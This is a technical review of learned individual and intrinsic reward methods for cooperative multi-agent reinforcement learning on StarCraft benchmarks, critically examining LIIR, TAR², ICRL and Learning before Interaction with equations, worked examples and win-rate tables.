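$$\max_{\eta}\; J^{\text{team}}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_i = \arg\max_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta_i, \eta)$$

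Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s policy, $J_i$ is its expected return with the individual reward included, and $J^{\text{team}}$ is the expected return from the built-in reward alone. Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a whole new team after every change to $\eta$. Methods of this kind therefore take one policy step and then check how the individual reward influenced it:

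$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta_i, \eta)$$

$$\nabla_{\eta} J^{\text{team}} = \nabla_{\theta_i'} J^{\text{team}}\;\nabla_{\eta}\,\theta_i'$$

The second line is the chain rule. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025) write it out for a successor to LIIR in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*. The right-hand side multiplies the effect of the policy change on the team's return by the effect of the individual reward on the policy. If a reward pushed the agent towards actions that helped the team, the update increases that reward.

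Suppose a wounded marine either retreats or shoots, each with probability one half. Retreating leads to a team return of 10 and shooting to 9.5. The individual reward for retreating, $\eta$, starts at zero, and both $\lambda$ and the learning rate $\alpha$ are 1. If the policy is a logistic function, one policy update raises the probability of retreating to 53%. A slightly higher $\eta$ would have raised both that probability and the team's return a little more. The gradient for $\eta$ is about +0.03, so $\eta$ increases. If retreating had led to a lower team return than shooting, the gradient would have been negative.

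Like any learner, LIIR has to estimate the difference between 10 and 9.5 from noisy battles. Its advantage may be that the network can store what it has learned about retreats and apply it immediately in similar situations. The learned rewards seem to reflect something like this, since units below half health in LIIR's StarCraft tests generally got a low individual reward for attacking.

A weakness is that the update accounts for only a single policy step. A reward that helps the team only after many rounds of training, for example because teammates first have to learn how to respond, won't show a benefit within that step.

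### How LIIR did in StarCraft

Du and colleagues tested LIIR in the battles 3m, 8m, 2s3z and 3s5z against methods that included QMIX and COMA. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, agreed that LIIR outperformed those methods in these battles. They also called it a straightforward extension of a known single-agent method. One reviewer pointed out that many of the agents' learned reward curves overlap, which raises doubts about whether the rewards make the agents behave differently.

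LIIR's results in later comparisons are mixed. In *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), LIIR learned faster on 2c_vs_64zg than LICA, the method the paper introduces. The suggested explanation is that a team of only two Colossi may depend more on individual skill than on cooperation. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, LIIR was the only method that failed with the dense reward on 2m_vs_1z, where two marines face one Zealot. With the semi-sparse reward, it did worse than MASER.

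Several successors change how the individual rewards work. In *AIIR-MIX*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) combine individual and team rewards with a network instead of adding them, and report higher win rates than LIIR and QMIX. Mai and colleagues rank the agents to force their individual rewards to differ, which makes teammates compete. They report better results than LIIR and MAPPO, but both papers' tests compare whole algorithms, not just rewards.

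LIGHT returns to partly designed rewards. It uses decision trees to extract rules from recorded games, then gives each agent a higher reward the closer its action preferences are to those rules. On 3m, one rule favours moving over attacking for an agent with less than 15 health. With the semi-sparse reward, LIGHT outperformed the other methods, and it did worse when the rules were replaced with random preferences. But with the dense reward, most of the methods won nearly 100% of battles on 3m, 4m and 5m, so a learned reward had almost no room to improve the results.

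LIIR therefore adds learned individual rewards to the built-in reward rather than replacing it. It also uses the built-in reward to evaluate the individual rewards. If the game gives too many points for damage in lost battles, LIIR will help the team collect those points.

### Learned shaping without a central view

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tested whether agents can learn useful individual rewards on their own. The task was again cooperative navigation, with three agents, three landmarks and penalties for collisions. In the new method, DMARL-RSA, each agent has its own policy, value function and shaping network, all of which use only local information. Akella compared it with MAPPO and with IPPO, in which each agent learns independently with PPO and has no shaping network. Akella trained each method three times, for 5,000 episodes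 each time.

| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with a central value function | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.27 |
| IPPO, independent learners | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DMARL-RSA, independent learners with learned shaping | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.89 |

The learned shaping did not measurably improve on plain independent learning. Akella's explanations include teammates' changing behaviour and the agents' lack of information about one another. Agents can't easily learn a reward for going somewhere different from their teammates if they don't know where those teammates are going.

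The large gap to MAPPO is harder to interpret, because MAPPO had by far the highest score but covered the fewest landmarks. Akella attributes this to strategic positioning, but the scores may simply not measure the same thing. The environment's own reward consists of negative distances and collision penalties, so it can't be positive. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include some of the hand-designed bonuses that Akella added for covering and approaching landmarks. Akella writes that all three methods received these bonuses, but the settings listed for DMARL-RSA don't include them.

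Apart from decentralization, DMARL-RSA also differs from LIIR in how it trains the shaping network. Akella describes training it jointly with the policy, without a separate step that tests whether the shaping raises the team's return. The experiment is decent evidence that adding a learned reward isn't enough by itself, but one task and three runs are too few to establish a fundamental limit.

### TAR²: dividing up a final score

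If five marines fight for 40 steps and receive their whole score of 10.4 at the end, 200 combinations of agent and time step could share the credit. Giving each an equal share of 0.052 would produce the right total but would not show which marines' actions contributed to the score, or when.

*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution (TAR²), which learns to divide the final score unequally across time steps and agents. One part of its network analyses how steps at different times relate to the final score, and another how the agents' contributions relate to one another. Each agent can then train on its own shares with a single-agent algorithm such as IPPO.

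The aim is to reduce noise. The paper splits the advantage, which measures how much better than average an action turned out, into a part that comes from agent $i$ and a part that comes from its teammates:

$$A = A_i + A_{\neg i}$$

Only agent $i$'s share, $A_i$, should affect its policy, but standard algorithms such as MAPPO use the total, $A$. If five agents contribute independent amounts with the same variance, the total has five times the variance of one agent's share. An agent then needs about five times as many samples to estimate the effect of its own action with the same precision.

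The TAR² paper proves that redistribution functions of a suitable form are equivalent to potential-based shaping, so a policy that is optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one. It also proves that each policy update points in the same direction under both rewards. Since the goal stays the same, any advantage would have to come from less noisy updates. In the paper's experiments, TAR² made learning faster and more stable, and single-agent algorithms trained on its rewards did as well as or better than standard multi-agent methods.

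The proof doesn't guarantee that a partly trained network has learned a function of the required form. TAR² also keeps any flaws in the final score, such as the points that SMAClite awards for kills in lost battles.

### Replacing the reward with a goal

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) drop the built-in reward and give the team the single goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero. Their method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), learns how likely each action is to lead to a given outcome, then chooses actions that make the goal more likely.

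One network turns an agent's observation and action into a point in an abstract space, and another does the same for an outcome, such as "total enemy health is 120". The score of a pair is the negative distance between its two points:

$$f(o_i, a_i, g) = -\lVert \phi(o_i, a_i) - \psi(g) \rVert$$

Each training example pairs an action from a recorded battle with an outcome that the team reached later in the same battle. Training moves the points for the action and its outcome closer together, and moves the action's point away from the outcomes in other examples. If the correct outcome is at distance 1 and a wrong one at distance 3, the model assigns the correct one a probability of $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3})$, or 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry calculation again, but the labels come from what happened later in the battle instead of from a judge.

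The agents can therefore learn from defeats. From a battle that ends with 120 enemy health left, the network can learn which actions lead to that result, and it may generalize to actions that reduce enemy health to zero. With a win-only reward, an ordinary learner gets a reward of zero for every defeat, no matter how much health the enemy has left.

Nimonkar and colleagues tested ICRL on five SMAX maps. The figures are the highest average win rates reached during training, over five runs:

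| Map | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 2s3z | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 8m | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 95% | 0% | 0% |

On four maps, ICRL was the only one of the three methods to win any battles, and on 3m its win rate was almost three times MAPPO's 36%. MAPPO's result has a standard deviation of 49 points, which would be consistent with two runs that learned to win and three that never did. On 2s3z, MASER and LAGMA, two methods designed for sparse rewards, also won at most 1% of battles.

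The results on randomized SMACv2 battles were less one-sided. MAPPO's final policy was better on average with five agents, but ICRL had a higher win rate with ten.

Nimonkar and colleagues also examined how the agents' behaviour changed during training on 2s3z. At first the units fled to the edge of the map and died there. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies, and after about 4 million steps they used kiting and focus fire. In a separate comparison on this map, ICRL won 18% of battles after 4 million steps and 82% after 8 million. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, which also learns from outcomes the team reached, won 38% after 8 million. Adding various kinds of random exploration to MAPPO produced no wins.

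The agents did, however, learn from more than wins and defeats. ICRL's training outcomes are levels of enemy health, which contain much of the information in SMAC's damage points. In one test on 2s3z, Nimonkar and colleagues instead used the team's full observations as outcomes, and ICRL did even better. A designer therefore doesn't have to single out enemy health, but the full observations still include it.

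The other methods received +1 for a win and 0 otherwise. ICRL learned far more than they did without points for damage and kills, but this doesn't show that a goal is better than SMAC's default reward, which includes those points. With that reward, QMIX and VDN won most of their battles on 3s_vs_5z in the original SMAC tests. Those results aren't directly comparable with results from SMAX, but they suggest that the shaped reward would remove much of the difference between ICRL and the other methods.

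## The direct test: Learning before Interaction against the built-in reward

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published Learning before Interaction (LBI), a system that learns a reward from recorded SMAC battles and then trains a new team on it. They also trained a team on SMAC's built-in reward inside the same system, which makes this the most direct comparison available. On the game's own scale of 20, the team with the learned reward scored 19.47, compared with 16.68 for the team with the built-in reward. The gap is fairly clear, but its cause is much less clear because the two rewards probably differed in more than whether they were learned or hand-designed.

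### Recorded battles and a simulator

The data cover ten SMAC maps, with 50,000 recorded battles for each. The teams in the recordings used EMC and IIE, two algorithms designed to explore well. A program turns every recorded state into a picture by drawing the units and their health bars on the map's terrain.

The same program uses templates to write a task description for each battle. The description gives the terrain, the number and types of units on both sides, and the enemy's remaining health at the end. For a victory, the stated task is to destroy the enemy completely. For a defeat, it is to reach the health totals that the two sides ended with.

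LBI uses these data to learn a world model, a simulator that replaces the game during training. A transformer takes the task description and everything that has happened so far, then predicts the next picture, the next state and what each agent will observe. It predicts the next state as a change from the current one. When Liu and colleagues had it predict the whole state instead, the prediction error rose from 0.016 to 0.434 and the final team's return fell from 18.91 to 14.25, averaged over eight maps. Removing the pictures lowered the return only to 18.63.

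The transformer also predicts the agents' next actions. Because it learns from recordings of good play, this part is in effect a cloned expert policy, and LBI reuses it later.

Simulated battles can contain errors that the real game doesn't allow, such as a dead marine that keeps moving. LBI therefore treats a unit as dead once its predicted health drops below zero. From then on it blanks the unit's observations and actions and gives it no reward.

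Liu and colleagues kept the reward out of the simulator so that one simulator could serve several tasks. This separation also lets them replace the learned reward with the built-in one.

### How LBI learns its reward

A second transformer assigns each agent its own reward at each step. It is bidirectional, so it uses the whole battle, including what happens after that step. The reward for a marine's retreat at step 12 can therefore depend on what the marine did at step 30, whereas SMAC's rule only compares each state with the next. LBI can assign rewards only after a simulated battle ends, but this is not a drawback because learning can take place afterwards.

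The training follows the usual loop of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an inner-loop policy trains on the current reward. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\Big[\sum_{i,t}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_{i,t}(\tau;\phi)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i,t}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_{i,t}(\tau;\phi)\Big] + \lambda\sum_{i,t,a}\hat r_{i,t}(a)^2$$

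Here $\hat r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s learned reward at step $t$, $\phi$ stands for the reward network's parameters, $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ is the inner-loop policy. The last term penalizes large rewards for all actions an agent could take, taken or not. The loss on Liu and colleagues' conference slides includes this penalty without a weight, so $\lambda$ is added here.

Suppose a marine has four options, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and discounting doesn't matter. The experts retreat 80% of the time and shoot 20%. The current policy retreats 30% of the time, shoots 50%, advances 20% and never stops. Each action's best reward is then simply the experts' frequency minus the policy's:

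| Action | Experts | Current policy | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 80% | 30% | +0.5 |
| Shoot | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Advance | 0% | 20% | −0.2 |
| Stop | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Stopping gets a reward of zero because there is no evidence about it. Without the penalty, nothing in the loss would determine this reward, and the network might generalize to a high value by accident. A new team would then find the action and exploit it. As Tian and colleagues' formula shows, expert recordings do little to determine the rewards for actions that experts avoid, so LBI pulls those rewards towards zero.

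Some smaller rules keep the process stable. Training stops raising the reward for an expert's action once it is 2 points above the reward for the policy's action. It sets a target reward of zero for impossible actions, such as attacking an enemy out of range, and it alternates between five policy updates and five reward updates.

LBI also learns from defeats. Its reward network takes a task description as input, so every recording can count as a demonstration of the outcome it reached. For example, a battle that the team lost with 45 points of enemy health remaining demonstrates how to finish with 45 points remaining. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. To train a team that wins, the user then gives the description of a complete victory.

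This makes the learned reward a little less independent of SMAC's designers than it looks. The description includes the enemy's remaining health at the end, and if enemies don't recover, that contains the same information as the total damage dealt. LBI does drop the step-by-step reward for damage.

### The reward for a wounded marine

Liu and colleagues illustrate the learned reward with one moment on 5m_vs_6m. Marine 1 has little health left and the enemies are focusing their fire on it. It has to fall back at once or it will die and weaken a team that is already outnumbered. The expert teams handle such moments by leapfrogging, in which healthier marines move to the front while the wounded one withdraws.

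The learned reward is much higher for moving left, away from the enemy, than for any of the marine's other actions, while SMAC's reward has no such peak.

This is the kind of early credit that a damage-based reward lacks, and it illustrates well how a learned reward could speed up training. But it is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues show one marine at one moment, and the loss is designed to give high rewards to actions the experts take more often than the current policy. If the experts retreat here, a high reward for retreating shows that the fitting worked. A policy cloned from the experts would also give retreating a high probability at this moment, without using any reward.

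### Training a team on the learned reward

With both networks trained, a new team starts from random behaviour and plays in the simulator. The reward network then labels the finished battles, and the team learns from them. The objective is

$$\max_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}\left(\hat r_{i,t} - \alpha\log\frac{\bar\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{q(a_{i,t}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

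Here $\bar\pi$ is the new policy and $q$ is the simulator's cloned expert policy, which takes the preceding sequence $x$ as input. The logarithm is positive when an agent's new policy gives an action a higher probability than $q$ does, so the team is penalized for departing from recorded play, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

For a single decision, the best policy is proportional to $q\,e^{\hat r/\alpha}$. Suppose $q$ gives shooting a probability of 90% and retreating 10%, but the learned reward for retreating is one point higher. The new team then retreats 23% of the time if $\alpha$ is 1 and 86% of the time if $\alpha$ is 0.25. LBI therefore combines a learned reward with imitation, and $\alpha$ determines how much each contributes.

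This term also protects against the simulator's errors. If a team strays far from the recorded play, the simulator's predictions become unreliable, and the team might learn tricks that don't work in the real game.

The agents learn with independent Q-learning and share one network, without a mixing network like QMIX's. This choice matters a lot for the comparison with the built-in reward.

### Win rates against other imitation methods

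Liu and colleagues first compared LBI with methods that learn from the recordings without training directly on SMAC's reward. MADT, the multi-agent decision transformer, predicts each agent's next action from the sequence so far. The figures are test win rates in percent:

| Map | Behaviour cloning | MA-AIRL | Multi-agent T-REX | MAPT | MADT | LBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 16 | 8 | 65 | 75 | 61 | 95 |
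| 10m_vs_11m | 26 | 42 | 49 | 67 | 83 | 90 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 17 | 25 | 22 | 58 | 62 | 71 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0 | 0 | 55 | 72 | 81 | 93 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14 | 12 | 50 | 56 | 80 | 88 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 9 | 16 | 28 | 37 | 31 | 67 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 0 | 36 | 35 | 27 | 83 |
| corridor | 0 | 1 | 31 | 46 | 70 | 87 |
| MMM2 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 19 | 54 | 96 |
| Average | 9 | 11 | 40 | 52 | 61 | 86 |

LBI had the highest win rate on every map. Its lead over MADT was only 7 to 12 points on four maps, including 5m_vs_6m, but 56 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

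Three of the weaker methods also learn a reward, so learning one is not enough by itself. Data quality may have limited T-REX and MAPT. Both need examples of better and worse play, but almost all the recorded battles were victories. On 5m_vs_6m, every victory has the same undiscounted return of 20, so ranking by return can't place a well-played win above a lucky one.

### Why did behaviour cloning do so badly?

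Behaviour cloning won between 0% and 26% of battles, although it copied teams with an average return of 19.64 out of 20. On 5m_vs_6m, the cloned team won 14% of its battles. The recordings it copied there have an average return of 19.83, so the experts must have won about 98% or 99% of theirs if the usual scoring applies.

Liu and colleagues explain that cloning can't avoid poor solutions because it imitates all past play. That explanation would make sense for recordings of mixed quality, but these recordings contained very little bad play.

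Other researchers have had far better results from cloning. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested cloning on expert data and on data of mixed quality. The table compares those win rates with the ones from Liu and colleagues' experiment. CFCQL, the 2023 paper's own method, trains on SMAC's built-in reward.

| Map | Cloning, Liu and colleagues | Cloning, 2023 expert data | Cloning, 2023 mixed data | CFCQL, 2023 expert data | LBI |
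|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 0% | 98% | 21% | 99% | 93% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14% | 82% | 21% | 84% | 88% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 9% | 60% | 27% | 70% | 67% |

On 3s_vs_5z, cloning failed completely in one experiment and won nearly every battle in the other. The data sets differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a 98-point difference is hard to attribute to the data when both sets contain expert play. The cloning baseline in Liu and colleagues' experiment looks more like cloning from mixed data, or worse.

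MADT's results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues replaced the target return that MADT normally receives with the task description. This made it essentially behaviour cloning with a transformer and a label for the outcome, and it averaged 61%. Copying the recordings can therefore work reasonably well, even on Liu and colleagues' own data.

The paper doesn't describe how the cloning baseline was set up, so we can only guess why it failed. The network may have lacked memory, which would hurt agents that see only part of the battlefield. Cloned teams also drift into situations that the recordings don't cover, where one mistake leads to the next. The recorded teams may also have followed conflicting conventions. Suppose half of them fall back to the left and half to the right. If five marines each copy one of the two at random, they will all choose the same side only one time in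 16.

Whatever the cause, the gap between LBI and cloning is a poor measure of how much a learned reward helps. Measured against a competent clone, the benefit might be a few points on these three maps, or nothing.

### Returns against offline methods with the built-in reward

Liu and colleagues also compared LBI with five methods that learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings, and that use SMAC's own reward. This comparison covers four maps and reports returns:

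| Map | Recorded battles | Five offline methods, lowest to highest | LBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 19.83 | 8.76 to 10.38 | 18.96 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 19.98 | 17.10 to 19.25 | 20.45 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 18.84 | 9.74 to 12.74 | 18.97 |
| corridor | 19.69 | 6.64 to 17.10 | 19.50 |

LBI is far ahead on 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z. A return of 10.38 on 5m_vs_6m means a win rate of at most 52%, and probably much lower.

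On 2c_vs_64zg, the return is a poor guide to how often the team wins. LBI's return of 20.45 exceeds the nominal maximum of 20, although the team won only 71% of its battles. Even if every lost battle had ended with just one nearly dead zergling left, the average would have been 19.6. The remaining 0.85, equivalent to about 130 points of health per battle, presumably comes from zerglings that recovered health and then lost it again.

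Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the offline methods did poorly because SMAC's damage-based reward is inefficient for learning the best policy, or because the methods are too conservative. Offline methods have to be cautious about actions that are missing from the recordings, and a method that applies this caution to whole joint actions may penalize an agent for a good choice because its teammates chose badly.

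The results for CFCQL strongly favour the second hypothesis. An older method, MACQL, penalizes the estimated value of joint actions that depart from the recordings, and this penalty grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of five agents departs by one unit, the joint departure is $2^5 - 1 = 31$. CFCQL varies one agent's action at a time and averages the results, which gives 1. On 5m_vs_6m, MACQL won 1% of battles and CFCQL won 84%, although both trained on the same expert recordings with the same built-in reward.

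The built-in reward also helped where cloning did poorly. On mixed data for 5m_vs_6m, CFCQL won 76% of battles and cloning won 21%. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) reports a similar result for mixed data on the map 2s3z, where a newer method won 97% and cloning won 44%. A learner can evidently use SMAC's reward to pick out the good play in mixed recordings.

*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) gives further reason to distrust such comparisons. Its simple, carefully built baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 data sets. Small choices, such as how long to train, can also reverse a ranking. On the map 8m, one offline method led behaviour cloning after 25,000 training steps but trailed it after 50,000.

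Formanek and colleagues also list returns for the offline methods on another collection of good recordings, and these are close to those Liu and colleagues report. One simple baseline reached 12.36 on 5m_vs_6m, more than any of the five methods in the table but far below LBI's 18.96. So LBI's lead over these methods may well be real, but the methods are weak, and the versions of the game may differ. Formanek and colleagues note that two published data sets for 5m_vs_6m are incompatible because one comes from a modified version of SMAC.

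### Swapping the reward inside LBI

The most informative experiment changes the reward and leaves the rest of the system in place, at least nominally. Liu and colleagues ran it on four of the training maps: 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and MMM2. They also removed LBI's two safeguards, the penalty on large rewards and the pull towards recorded play. The figures are averages and standard deviations over five runs:

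| Version | Built-in return |
|---|---|
| LBI with its learned reward | 19.47 ± 0.77 |
| Without the pull towards recorded play | 18.82 ± 1.28 |
| Without the penalty on large rewards | 17.85 ± 0.59 |
| LBI with SMAC's built-in reward | 16.68 ± 1.55 |
| Learned reward without either safeguard | 12.35 ± 2.38 |

The learned reward outperformed the built-in one by 2.79 points, a large gap compared with the spread. The measure also favours the policy trained on the built-in reward, so that policy must have fallen well short of the best one for its own reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning a reward from demonstrations may be more accessible and valuable than reconstructing the one human experts defined. The learned reward also did better on maps outside the training data.

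Much of the advantage depends on the penalty on large rewards. Without it, the learned reward leads by only 1.17 points, too little to be confident about with five runs. With neither safeguard, it does much worse than the built-in reward. The learned reward is apparently better here only if it is also conservative about actions that the recordings don't contain.

The built-in reward has no such penalty. If the simulator wrongly predicts that some odd manoeuvre destroys three enemies, SMAC's formula rewards the team for all three. A fairer test would apply a similar penalty to both rewards. Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether the team with the built-in reward was still trained to stay close to recorded play.

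### How many more battles did the learned reward win?

Liu and colleagues report only returns for this experiment, and returns on these four maps are an unusually poor measure of win rate because a win accounts for just 12% to 17% of the points. If enemies didn't recover, a team that lost every battle with one nearly dead enemy left would average about 17.0. The team with the built-in reward averaged 16.68, so its win rate could be anywhere from 0% to 83%. By the same calculation, a return of 19.47 implies a win rate between 79% and 97%.

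In the main experiment, LBI won an average of 83% of its games on the same four maps. If the ablation used similar teams, then either LBI's defeats must have been extremely narrow, or enemies that recovered during the game inflated the score. All four maps have enemies that regain health or shields, or a Medivac that heals them.

The gap in win rate is probably large. If the team with the built-in reward averaged 12 points in its defeats, for instance, its win rate was about 59%, or 24 percentage points below LBI's. But the gap could be much smaller or larger, and reporting the win rates would have settled the question.

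### The experts probably trained on the built-in reward

LBI's reward comes from recordings of very strong teams. Liu and colleagues don't say which reward those teams trained on, but in a separate comparison they list EMC among the methods that use SMAC's own reward, so the teams almost certainly trained on SMAC's reward too.

On the four maps of the ablation, the recorded battles have an average return of 19.48, and LBI's team scored 19.47. The team matched its experts almost exactly, as the theory of imitation predicts. On 5m_vs_6m it fell short, scoring 18.96 against the experts' 19.83.

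If the experts did train on the built-in reward, it can produce teams that score about 19.5 on these maps, given a suitable algorithm and enough play in the real game. In that case, the ablation shows that the same reward produced a weaker team with a different learner inside a simulator. This fits the view that damage points make learning slower or harder, and is evidence against the view that they prevent a team from playing well or teach it the wrong goal on these maps.

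Liu and colleagues may have kept only the better battles in the recordings, in which case the average return overstates how well the experts played. Their standard deviation of 2.16 for 5m_vs_6m also can't be right under the usual scoring, because returns between 0 and 20 with an average of 19.83 can't have a standard deviation above 1.84. The scoring on this map may have been slightly different, or the table may contain an error.

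The learned reward also had an advantage because it drew on what the experts discovered over long training, including manoeuvres such as leapfrogging, whereas the damage formula contains only the designers' guess at what matters. Both teams may have benefited from the cloned policy in the simulator, but only one had a reward that reflected expert play. The ablation therefore compares the damage formula with a reward learned from experts who were themselves trained on a formula.

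### One reward for the team or one for each agent

LBI's reward network gives each agent its own reward, while Liu and colleagues describe SMAC's reward as global. They don't mention dividing it among the agents for the ablation, so every agent in the comparison team most likely received the same reward.

That would put the built-in reward at a serious disadvantage, because LBI trains its teams with independent Q-learning. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests on 3s5z, independent Q-learning did far worse than QMIX when both used the same shared reward. It is enough for LBI because the reward network assigns credit to each agent in advance.

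The gap of 2.79 points may therefore come from individual credit rather than from replacing damage points with a learned function. Two further runs could separate these explanations. In one, all agents would receive the sum of their learned rewards, removing individual credit. In the other, QMIX or difference rewards would assign each agent credit for the built-in reward. If the gap disappeared in either run, the designers' choice of points would not explain it.

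### An exact reward or a reconstructed one

The comparison team trained in the simulator without StarCraft II running, so the built-in reward had to come from somewhere other than the game. Liu and colleagues label it "ground-truth rewards", but their conclusion refers to reconstructing the reward, and they don't explain how they obtained it.

One option is to apply SMAC's reward formula to the simulated states. This is feasible because the reward depends on the enemies' health before and after each step, as the equation in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. Although the formula is exact, the predicted health values would contain errors. The points for a kill or a win depend on health reaching zero, so even a small error can make a bonus arrive early, late or not at all.

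The other option is to train a network to predict the rewards stored in the recordings. Such a network adds errors. Its training data would also contain very few defeats, so it might learn poorly what distinguishes a lost battle from a won one. The word "reconstructing" suggests this option but doesn't confirm that it was used.

Predicted rewards can work well in a simulator. In *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) trained teams in a world model that also predicts SMAC's reward. The teams won at least 85% of battles on several easy maps after only 50,000 samples from the game. However, their system keeps training on recent experience, so it can correct errors that would persist if it trained on a fixed set of recordings. The four maps in the ablation are also among SMAC's harder ones.

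### No code, no replication, and a few relatives

Readers could answer most of these questions with the code and data. In their NeurIPS paper's checklist, Liu and colleagues wrote that they had chosen not to release either "at present" because they first wanted to engage further with the research community and ensure that any release would be safe and responsible. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a later release, an independent replication or a direct successor.

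Later research on StarCraft simulators, including Deihim and colleagues' system, has not repeated the comparison of rewards. *MA-JEPA* (2026) tests another multi-agent world model on eight SMAC maps, including 2c_vs_64zg and corridor. The model uses the actions of all agents to predict what happens next, because one marine's action alone doesn't determine whether an enemy survives. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) introduces a simulator for the full game that predicts future observations as structured text.

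Researchers could run a cleaner test without Liu and colleagues' files. The code and recordings behind CFCQL are public, and the recordings cover 3s_vs_5z, 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z at several levels of quality. Researchers could learn a reward from those recordings, train agents on it, and compare their win rates with those already available for a strong cloning baseline and a strong offline method that uses SMAC's own reward.

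## Zero-shot tests on unseen scenarios

SMAC's damage formula works on any map without data. A reward learned from recordings is a practical alternative only if it also works in unrecorded battles. Zero-shot tests check this, but they differ a lot in what carries over to the new scenario.

### Carrying over a policy, a reward or a simulator

In policy transfer, trained agents play the new scenario without further training. In reward transfer, researchers freeze a reward function and use it to train new agents on the new scenario in the real game. In simulator transfer, researchers keep the reward function and a learned simulator, and new agents train in the simulator before they play any real battles.

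| Test | What carries over | Practice in the new scenario | Possible reasons for a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy transfer | Trained agents | None | The agents' habits suit only the old scenarios |
| Reward transfer | A reward function | Real games | The reward misleads the new agents, or they practise too little |
| Simulator transfer | A reward function and a simulator | Simulated games | The reward misleads the new agents, or the simulator makes errors |

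Reward transfer best isolates the effect of the reward. In policy transfer, the agents have stopped learning, so the reward plays no part in the new scenario. A good result shows that they learned general skills, perhaps with the reward's help. Simulator transfer is more demanding because both the reward and the simulator have to work, which also makes a failure harder to explain.

Reward transfer limits data the least. Only the reward is zero-shot, and the new agents may play millions of steps in the new scenario.

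### Learning before Interaction on ten new maps

Learning before Interaction (LBI) transfers its simulator to new maps. For each map, the simulator needs only a picture of the starting position and a task description. A new team then trains inside it. Liu and colleagues describe this as generalizing "without retraining", which is true of the simulator and the reward network but not of the team.

The ten new maps recombine units from the training maps. For example, 6m_vs_7m adds one marine to each side of 5m_vs_6m, and 3s5z_vs_3s7z adds one zealot to the enemy side of 3s5z_vs_3s6z. None of the maps has a new unit type, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator generalizes poorly to unit types missing from its data.

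The table gives win rates in percent, ordered by LBI's lead over MADT, which is the example of policy transfer here:

| Unseen map | MADT | Multi-agent T-REX | LBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c_vs_32zg | 2 | 11 | 58 |
| 1c3s6z | 16 | 58 | 65 |
| 6m | 49 | 37 | 98 |
| 1c3s | 16 | 24 | 56 |
| 1c2s7z | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| 3s2z_vs_2s3z | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s7z | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 6m_vs_7m | 73 | 33 | 81 |
| 9m_vs_11m | 76 | 71 | 75 |
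| 3s4z | 90 | 80 | 88 |
| Average | 34 | 34 | 59 |

LBI beat MADT on eight maps and was slightly behind on 3s4z and 9m_vs_11m, where the differences were about the size of the spread between runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning a reward generalizes better than adapting a policy.

The T-REX results count against that conclusion, because T-REX also learns a reward but beat MADT on only five maps and had practically the same average. As on the training maps, learning a reward was not enough by itself.

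LBI's lead over MADT also didn't grow on the new maps. It averaged 25 percentage points there and on the nine training maps with reported win rates, and both methods' win rates fell about 27 points from the training maps to the new ones. If rewards generalized better than policies, MADT should have lost more. The comparison is rough because the two sets of maps differ in difficulty, but it suggests that LBI is simply the stronger method on both.

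The largest lead was on 1c_vs_32zg, where a single Colossus faces 32 zerglings. Better coordination can't explain this lead, because the Colossus has no teammates.

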